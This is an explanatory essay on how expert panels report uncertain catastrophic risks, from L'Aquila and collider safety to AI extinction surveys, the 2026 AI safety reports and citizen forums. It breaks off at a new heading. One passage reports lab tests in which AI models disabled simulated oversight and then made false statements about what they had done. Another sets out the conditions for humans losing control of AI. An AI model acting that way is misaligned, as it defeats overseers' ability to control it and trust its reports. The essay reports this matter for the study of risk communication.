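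In a Pew Research Center survey in April 2020, 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public interest, about the same as before the pandemic. By October 2023 the figure had fallen to 73%, with most of the loss among Republicans, and a year later it was 76%. The first reassurances had already failed by April 2020, so they did not cause an immediate collapse in trust. The later drop followed years of argument over masks, school closures and vaccines, and the surveys cannot separate these causes.

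Old reassurances later embarrassed the people who gave them. Ammari (2025), in *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, analysed 275,124 tweets about the CDC from January 2020 to January 2022. Users kept the agency's earlier statements as "receipts" and quoted them when its advice changed. In April 2020, for example, the CDC began to recommend masks after first advising against them. Sceptical users stayed in these discussions longer than approving ones. People who tweet about the CDC are not typical of the public, but the study shows why a panel should put the date and its available evidence in the same sentence as its conclusion, since critics can easily crop out a caveat further down the page.

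### L'Aquila

The 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila led to manslaughter convictions, a more serious legal consequence than any in the pandemic cases. After months of small tremors, members of Italy's national commission on major risks met in the city on 31 March. The scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule it out. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, had told a television reporter that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy. He also agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people could relax with a glass of wine. The earthquake struck six days after the meeting.

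In October 2012 the trial court sentenced the six scientists and De Bernardinis to six years in prison each. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

Small tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely, so the reassurance was scientifically wrong as well as unlucky. The scientists' own view was defensible, but they let officials explain it to a frightened city. A panel that hears someone misstate its findings should publicly correct the error the same day.

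### H5N1 bird flu

Health agencies now usually separate the present danger of H5N1 bird flu from the danger it could pose if the virus evolves. By early 2025 the United States had confirmed 70 human cases since the start of 2024, mostly among people who worked with cattle or poultry. It had recorded one death and found no spread between people. The CDC rated the current risk to the general public as low. WHO and the UN's food and animal health partners gave the same rating, but rated the risk to people exposed to infected animals as low to moderate.

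The CDC also assesses the virus with its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool. Specialists score a strain on ten properties, such as how well it binds to human cells and how many people are already immune. They combine these into one score for how likely the strain is to start spreading easily between people and another for how much harm it would then do. In 2025 the CDC rated recent H5N1 strains as a moderate pandemic risk. The CDC uses the scores to rank viruses and help decide which vaccines to prepare, but they are not probabilities of a pandemic.

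This is clearer than the messages of January 2020, because someone who looks up both ratings can see that "low" refers to the present. But most news reports have room for only one rating, and "moderate" could mean a chance of 1% or 20%. The agencies could make a short message less likely to mislead by answering the question Alexander asked in 1976. They could say, "Your risk of catching H5N1 today is low, because it does not spread easily between people. If we find a cluster of cases that did not come from animals, we will raise that rating." People could then see a change in the rating as the system working rather than as a reversal.

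### Mirror bacteria

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*. The paper warns about hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. All known organisms make their proteins from left-handed amino acids, whereas mirror bacteria would use right-handed ones. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

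The group thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a large investment. It did not give a probability of catastrophe. It recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support work towards creating them. It did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

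The warning about mirror bacteria had several features that the 1976 committee's lacked. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with it so that others could check their reasoning. They said what evidence would change their minds. Some had hoped to build mirror cells themselves and were giving up that research, which makes it harder to accuse them of seeking money or attention. The action they asked for would also cause little disruption, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium.

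Many scientists took the warning seriously. Researchers discussed it at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Most of the dispute has been over which research to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, would help chemists produce mirror drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror cell is still very far off and that broad restrictions could block useful research.

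If everyone follows the group's advice, nobody will find out whether a mirror bacterium would have caused a catastrophe. Critics could then call the warning a false alarm, and the group would have no disaster to point to as proof. Laboratory work on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules can safely test parts of the argument. The group can report whether the results make its members more or less worried, which would let the public judge the warning without waiting for an outcome.

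## AI panels: reporting a risk that experts cannot measure or agree on

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and flu specialists can compare a new virus with earlier pandemics. AI specialists have no comparable theory or past cases for estimating the risk that humans permanently lose control of advanced AI. Their estimates range from practically zero to near certainty, so an AI panel has to report a risk that its own members may not agree is small.

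### Collider panels and the flawed argument

Physicists faced a similar problem when they built machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, a team of physicists that included Wit Busza assessed the risk that it would cause a catastrophe. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team found that the chance was below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". The figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, but with 6.5 billion people on Earth it allowed for an expected toll of up to 1.3 million deaths. After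 the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with the analysis, the team lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, put the chance of a strangelet disaster below 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why such a figure should not be trusted on its own. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

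A calculated probability is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound and P(X | not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose a panel calculates a risk of one in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The sound case contributes almost exactly one in a billion. The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the panel calculated.

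An argument can fail because its theory, model or arithmetic is wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to heat it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

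The RHIC safety argument also had a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that natural particle collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), another physicist's reason for thinking that accelerators couldn't make black holes also failed when string theory advanced.

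Ord and colleagues agree with one objection to the formula, that extra uncertainty can in general lower a risk as easily as raise it, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument should lower an estimate close to 100%. If an argument for a 99% chance of doom has a 1 in 5 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed, the overall chance is about 80%.

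A more serious weakness is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the worked example would be only 2 in a billion. The formula can show that a tiny figure is unreliable without providing a reliable replacement.

Independent arguments make a safety conclusion more reliable because all of them would have to fail for it to be wrong. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, used several to assess the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Cosmic rays have already produced collisions on Earth at least as energetic as the LHC's, in numbers equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. Particles made by cosmic rays move fast and might escape into space, whereas some made in the LHC would be slow enough to stay on Earth. But very dense stars would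 stop even the fast particles, and those stars still exist. Theory also predicts that any tiny black holes made in the LHC would evaporate at once.

Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A listener learns almost nothing from a figure that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger. Four of the five physicists worked at CERN, which runs the LHC. Ord and colleagues recommend having a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

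A small chance of error hardly changes a larger probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the astronomers' 3% rested on a flawed argument could raise it to 3.1% at most. Unlike collider panels, AI panels have no precise calculation that could contain a hidden flaw, and no natural equivalent of cosmic rays to show that superhuman AI is safe. They have to rely on judgement for nearly all of their estimate.

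### How far the estimates differ

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity compared experts on those threats with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki summarises the results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds estimates from the forecasting website Metaculus and from a 2020 book by Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the collider paper.

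| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes it | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
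| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 | Mean 5%, including about 3 points from AI |
| Ord | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | About 17%, including about 10 points from AI |

A few high answers can make the mean much larger than the median. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, both the same as in the survey's first question. A newspaper could accurately report either number, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

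The survey answers are also inconsistent. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the whole category. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Different researchers answered each question, so no individual had to notice the contradiction. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency.

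Researchers' answers about timing were also inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap of almost 70 years.

Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which the wording of a question changed college graduates' estimates of AI risk by a factor of nearly a million. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them from such a large effect. Only 15% of the researchers invited to their survey took part, and nobody knows whether the others would have been more or less worried.

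The tournament did not settle whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for superforecasters, and the two groups differed most about AI. Experts know the technology better, though some may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a better record, but only on forecasts spanning months or a few years. Participants discussed their reasons and had incentives to persuade one another, yet few changed their estimates.

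IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century as about 3%. This single figure does not show how widely participants disagreed. Excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since brought together 22 experts and forecasters with differing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed, according to its announcement of the project. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a partial answer from another survey. It found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that exposure was associated with how much risk they saw. Some thought of AI as a tool that people can control, others as an agent that people might not be able to control. Learning about safety arguments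 could have made people worried, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about them.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly over three years, making it easier to tell when experts have changed their minds. According to a summary published with *Introducing LEAP*, experts initially expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed of change. The institute had to correct its first report because of confusion over a question that involved predicting other people's answers. It repeated the question about AI's effect on society by 2040 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

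The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's latest round. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave one forecast for a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and another for such a catastrophe directly caused by AI. A death toll is easier to interpret than "severe disempowerment", but this definition leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control.

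*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and then revised their answers. They judged each of 24 AI risks to be more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70%, because 0.95^24 is about 0.29. If the same events would trigger all of them, the chance could be little more than 5%. Panels that estimate risks one at a time should therefore also estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

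A panel that calls AI catastrophe "a low-probability risk" is taking a side, because some experts do not think the probability is low. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. In the 2023 survey, one researcher in ten gave at least a 25% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if AI surpassed people at every task.

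### Whether to publish a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on a record of similar events, as insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do. For AI extinction they have only their own judgement. Nobody can check how good that judgement is, because a forecaster's success with ordinary events is weak evidence of skill with unprecedented ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

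The survey results support much of this criticism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing, selection bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees) as limitations of expert surveys. A government that budgeted on the 5% median would be relying on a figure that might have been 10% if the researchers had answered a different version of the question.

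The usual reply is that a panel which gives no number still leaves people with an impression of the odds. In 1976 the US health secretary treated an "unknown" chance of a flu pandemic as a reason to act, but another minister might have treated it as no cause for worry. Governments must also decide how much to spend on AI safety, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or cannot be reduced. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents' guesses are unreliable, but argue that people have to rely on educated guesses anyway.

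The case against publishing numbers is much stronger for a single average than for a full set of estimates clearly labeled as low-confidence. Someone who reads that panel members' estimates run from 0.01% to 40% will not mistake them for a measurement. The range also shows that the members disagree, which readers cannot tell from the word "may" alone.

A panel can also work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular policy. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion and would remove one-hundredth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If the risk is p, the programme saves p × $1 trillion on average, so it pays for itself when p is above 0.1%. Experts who put the risk at 1% and 50% could both support it, while someone who put it at one in a million would not. The figure for how much risk the programme removes is also a guess, but testing might improve it. This approach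 meets Narayanan and Kapoor's request for policies that work across many estimates, though experts still have to give rough estimates.

### Three warnings compared

Groups of experts have warned of an AI catastrophe in three prominent texts. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a one-sentence statement in May 2023. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 as the second edition of an assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Britain. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July.

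| | 2023 statement | February 2026 report | July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stood behind it | More than 350 signatories | Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a team of over 30 writers | The 40 members of the UN panel |
| Treatment of dissent | Critics could decline to sign | Describes opposing views without counting them | "Broad consensus", and members need not endorse every point |
| Likelihood of catastrophe | Not stated | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | "May" happen |
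| Confidence in that judgement | Not stated | No rating for loss of control | No rating for catastrophe |

The 2023 statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies. The statement is about what deserves attention, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. That probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also means that readers cannot tell from the number of signatures how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

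The comparison with other dangers doesn't fill this gap. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists one philosopher's estimates of the chance that various threats will cause human extinction within a century, including about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Two risks that both deserve to be global priorities can therefore differ thirtyfold in likelihood.

The report by Bengio and colleagues gives much more detail. Over 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Academics, companies and campaign groups also reviewed drafts. None of them signed the report the way people signed the 2023 statement. According to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, or even of Bengio, who had ultimate responsibility for it. Kapoor was one of the writers,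 and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers, so the contributors included people on both sides of the dispute about AI risk.

The report's section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and operate where they have the opportunity. The report describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight after being told to achieve a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about what they had done. It concludes that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not yet cause a loss of control.

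The writers trace the disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about those three conditions. Small differences on each can multiply into a very large one. If one expert gives a 90% chance to sufficient capabilities, then 50% to a harmful tendency, then 50% to an opportunity, the chance of all three is 22.5%. Another expert who says 20%, 10% and 10% gets 0.2%, which is more than 100 times lower, although the two differ by at most a factor of five on any one condition. A panel that published its members' answers to each question would show where they disagree, even if nobody trusted the combined probability.

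Bengio and colleagues used forecasts elsewhere, working with the Forecasting Research Institute on predictions of AI capabilities and with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on scenarios for 2030. For loss of control, they report that some experts find it implausible and others find it likely enough to deserve attention, but they don't say how many hold each view. They write in their summary that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". They give a good account of how severe loss of control could be, but not of how likely it is.

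The UN panel had less time. Its members started work in February 2026 and wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Their mandate is to document consensus and disagreement among scientists. They write that the gap between rapidly improving AI and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They don't define "catastrophic", and the examples that follow include fraud and financial manipulation as well as biotechnology.

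On economics, the UN panel reports a range of forecasts and the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. It adds that they disagree mostly about how labour markets will respond to AI, not about how fast AI will advance. This is much more informative than saying that something "may" happen. Since the panel was willing to cite experts' predictions about an uncertain future here, it could have reported the surveys on catastrophe in the same way.

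The three texts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Bengio signed the statement, chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the February report. The UN panel also cites that report repeatedly. As with the collider arguments, agreement between assessments is most reassuring, or most worrying, when they would not all fail for the same reason.

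### From "no guarantee" to a headline

The UN panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of violations was already accumulating. An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The finding is about whether agents follow instructions, and many failures to follow them do little harm.

Bengio made a broader claim in the United Nations (2026) press release of 1 July, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. The report's main text does not contain this sentence, but it does discuss possible catastrophes and the lack of reliable methods for controlling AI.

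Six days later, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) presented the lack of a guarantee as the panel's own conclusion. Shein quoted Bengio accurately further down, but readers of the opening would have thought all 40 scientists had agreed on that wording. The headline also replaced "cannot guarantee that AI will not" with "could", which is logically close but sounds more like a prediction.

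| Stage | Who or what the claim was about | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | AI agents | A guarantee that they will follow instructions |
| Press release | Increasingly capable AI | A guarantee against catastrophic harm |
| News article | "The technology" | The same guarantee, now as the panel's finding |

None of these versions gives a probability. Nobody can guarantee that AI will not cause a catastrophe, whether the chance is one in a billion or 90%. Ord and colleagues' formula implies that physicists could not strictly have guaranteed the LHC's safety either, because their argument might have been wrong.

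The phrase does convey something about confidence. Aircraft manufacturers can't guarantee that a plane won't crash, but they can produce test results and accident records to show that a crash is very unlikely. The UN panel's more specific complaint is that AI developers have no comparable evidence and that outsiders cannot check much of the evidence they do have. A co-chair could have said, "We don't know how likely an AI catastrophe is, and our members disagree. But nobody has a reliable way to show that the most advanced systems will stay under control." This would fit in a news story's first paragraph and be harder to mistake for a forecast.

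### A floor or a centre

At the launch, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript. She explained that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. The most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum that all of them agreed on.

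Panels that seek consensus sometimes understate a risk, as the IPCC did in its 2007 sea-level projection, which left out rapid ice loss. But the 1976 swine flu warning also began with a consensus, and it grew more alarming as it passed through the government.

Experts who disagree on a central estimate can still agree on a floor, or minimum probability. Suppose five panel members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. All five could agree that it is at least 0.1%. If they settled on "about 5%", two members would think the panel had understated the danger and two would think it had exaggerated. All five could also agree that AI "may" cause a catastrophe, but only because the word fits every estimate.

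The panel's disclaimer doesn't quite support Ressa either. If no member has to endorse every point, the report may include claims that some members consider too alarming, and may also omit worries that others hold. Negotiation can remove reassuring statements as well as frightening ones. She may still be right about this panel, since she was there. The public could check only by seeing what each member thought, for example in anonymous estimates collected before the negotiations began.

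### Criticism and later updates

Reporters at the launch mostly criticised the panel for doing too little. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before their release. An AFP reporter compared the panel with the IPCC, whose descriptions of climate science had not been enough to make governments act. Bengio answered that science and policy should stay separate, because facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and that other UN meetings would deal with policy.

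That is a good reason to leave out recommendations, but not likelihoods. The probability of a catastrophe is a question of fact, even when no one knows it well. The RHIC team stopped judging what risk was acceptable but still published its upper limit on the probability.

At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers expected AI progress to stall, while others thought it might accelerate sharply as AI took over more of the work of improving itself. He had no view on which would happen and wanted governments to prepare for all the plausible scenarios. But without even rough odds, a government can't use a list of scenarios to decide how to divide its money between them.

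The February report is already dated. It covers research published before December 2025 and describes AI agents as reliably failing at longer tasks. By July, the UN panel was reporting that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Anyone who repeats the February judgement that AI systems cannot yet cause a loss of control should therefore give its date.

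The UN panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more independence. This could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%. Neither report gives a starting figure, so comparing them shows that AI has become more capable but not whether experts now think a catastrophe is more likely.

The panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027, with shorter briefs before then. Its provisional list of topics for the briefs includes the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI regulation, but not loss of control. Its section on gaps in the evidence doesn't mention loss of control either. If the panel privately asked its 40 members for their estimates now and again before the full report, it could at least tell governments whether the members had become more worried and which new evidence had changed their minds.

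## Whether discussion between experts and citizens improves judgement

Someone who reads that AI "may" cause a catastrophe cannot ask the UN panel how likely its members think that is. At a deliberative forum, participants can ask experts such questions, and organisers can measure whether the answers change participants' minds. Finding out whether participants judge the risk better afterwards is much harder.

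### How a forum works

James Fishkin of Stanford University began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Organisers recruit a group that resembles the wider population, ideally by drawing names at random, and send everyone a balanced briefing. Participants then discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after. In the more careful studies, a control group answers both surveys without attending, which helps separate the effect of the forum from that of the news. A citizens' assembly uses similar methods but usually lasts longer and ends with joint recommendations.

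Even random recruitment leaves room for self-selection. For EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), a Swiss university wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who responded to the survey, 177 were willing to take part for four days. Organisers drew 40 participants from these volunteers, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and politics. The adjustment lowered the share of university graduates from 49% of volunteers to 38% of participants, but it could not correct for whatever made the volunteers, about one in 40 of those contacted, willing to spend that time discussing AI.

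### The asteroid forums in Phoenix and Boston

*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) gives the full results of the two forums that NASA and the ECAST network held in November 2014. ECAST advertised for participants and received 286 applications in Phoenix and 180 in Boston. It gave preference to groups with few applicants, limited the number of space enthusiasts and paid each participant $100. About 185 people came. Roughly a quarter had graduate degrees, compared with a tenth of Americans, and 11.5% called themselves conservative, compared with 40% in a national poll.

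The day began with a planetarium show. In each session participants watched a short video, talked at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, and voted anonymously. They also had 20 minutes to send questions to NASA specialists, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone.

In the first session, on finding asteroids, about 88% of participants chose space telescopes, at about $500 million each, over a larger ground-based network at $50 million a year. Tomblin and colleagues could not tell how seriously participants had considered other uses for the money.

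The next session covered four defences against an asteroid. Civil defence means warning people and preparing them for the impact. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid for years and slowly pulls it off course. A kinetic impactor rams the asteroid, and a nuclear blast deflects or destroys it. Participants received a card listing the drawbacks of each defence and could vote for several, or for no action. The organisers then changed the chance of impact and asked participants to vote again.

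| Asteroid | Chance of impact | Nuclear blast | Kinetic impactor | Civil defence | Gravity tractor | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional damage, in 4 years | 75% | 57% | 67% | 76% | Not offered | 4% |
| | 25% | 41% | 62% | 72% | Not offered | 6% |
| Continental damage, in 20 years | 50% | 73% | 60% | 43% | 48% | 2% |
| | 10% | 41% | 49% | 44% | 43% | 21% |
| Global damage, in 20 years | 10% | 70% | 48% | 40% | 26% | 6% |
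| | 50% | 75% | 44% | 43% | 18% | 6% |

For the asteroid that threatened a continent, cutting the chance of impact from 50% to 10% greatly reduced support for a nuclear blast and made people much more willing to do nothing. Their stronger response to the larger risk passed Weinstein and Sandman's check. For the asteroid that threatened the whole planet, raising the chance from 10% to 50% barely changed the votes.

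This could be probability neglect, since global destruction is more frightening. But a 10% chance of it already justifies almost any defence, and people who chose a nuclear blast at 10% had no stronger option at 50%. The order of the probabilities also differed, since half the participants heard the continental risk fall while the other half heard the global risk rise.

None of the scenarios was as unlikely as a typical tail risk. The smallest chance of impact was 10%, more than three times the peak figure for 2024 YR4. Participants also considered two probabilities in a row, which makes the difference between them easier to notice. They voted on the defences only after discussing them, so the votes cannot show whether discussion made participants more sensitive to probability.

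Many people chose the nuclear option reluctantly, as a last resort against the largest asteroids. They thought kinetic impactors were safer, and they liked civil defence partly because they could combine it with another option. In Issues in Science and Technology, David Gamez, a Phoenix participant, recalls worrying about nuclear fallout until others at his table asked whether that mattered when hundreds of millions of lives were at stake. Tomblin and colleagues point out that fallout was unlikely anyway, because the explosion would probably happen while the asteroid was still years from Earth. Gamez may have reached a sensible conclusion without learning the best reason for it.

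Some participants misused probabilities. One thought that a lower chance of impact made the chosen strategy more certain. Combining three uncertain defences can improve the odds, although Tomblin and colleagues also list a comment saying so as a misunderstanding. If each defence had a 60% chance of working and they failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%.

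The surveys, which had no control group, recorded gains in knowledge only by participants' own ratings. On a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), the average response to a statement about knowing that an international asteroid-detection network existed moved from 3.14 to 1.73. Participants also became more confident in judging the issues.

No survey question measured fear of asteroids or fatalism about them. Votes for no action are not evidence of fatalism either, because the organisers defined that option to mean that the risk was not worth the resources. A few written comments do sound fatalistic. One participant wrote "even if you know, you're effed" when considering civil defence against a much larger asteroid four years away.

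NASA also wanted advice on a mission to bring an asteroid, or part of one, into orbit around the Moon. About 76% of participants preferred taking a boulder from a large asteroid to capturing a small one whole, partly because they thought it would do more for planetary defence. NASA's leaders asked for a summary of the results, although the votes were not a formal criterion for the decision. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, says public support was not decisive but may have tipped the balance. NASA chose the boulder in March 2015, then dropped the whole Asteroid Initiative in 2017.

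The Brookings commentary *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* argued that the forums let the agency present its choice as socially robust as well as technically sound. That helps an agency, but it also gives the agency a reason to hold forums mainly when agreement seems likely. In this case, Johnson had expected the public to choose the boulder.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The two men then wrote up the audience's survey answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

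About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. The survey adapted the question about human extinction or severe disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, adding the assumption that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%.

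| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people gave the same answer twice. With such wide ranges, a few people can move the median a long way. For example, if five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, and one of them moves from 50% to 70%, the median rises from 50% to 70%, but the average rises by only four points.

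People who came to hear about a book with that title were probably not typical. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the researchers' 5%, though the added assumption may explain part of the gap. About 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%.

Soares co-wrote the study and was the only guest speaker at the event, so he had an interest in finding that it changed minds. The study had no control group, and people who had just heard his case may have felt pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results overstate the talk's effect.

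The finding about experts rests on ten people who called themselves experts. Even if a quarter of all such experts would have raised their estimates, a group of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75^10). The two who lowered their estimates are too few to show that the event made experts less worried. The newcomers provide stronger evidence that the event changed people's answers, because nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them.

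### Persuasion and calibration

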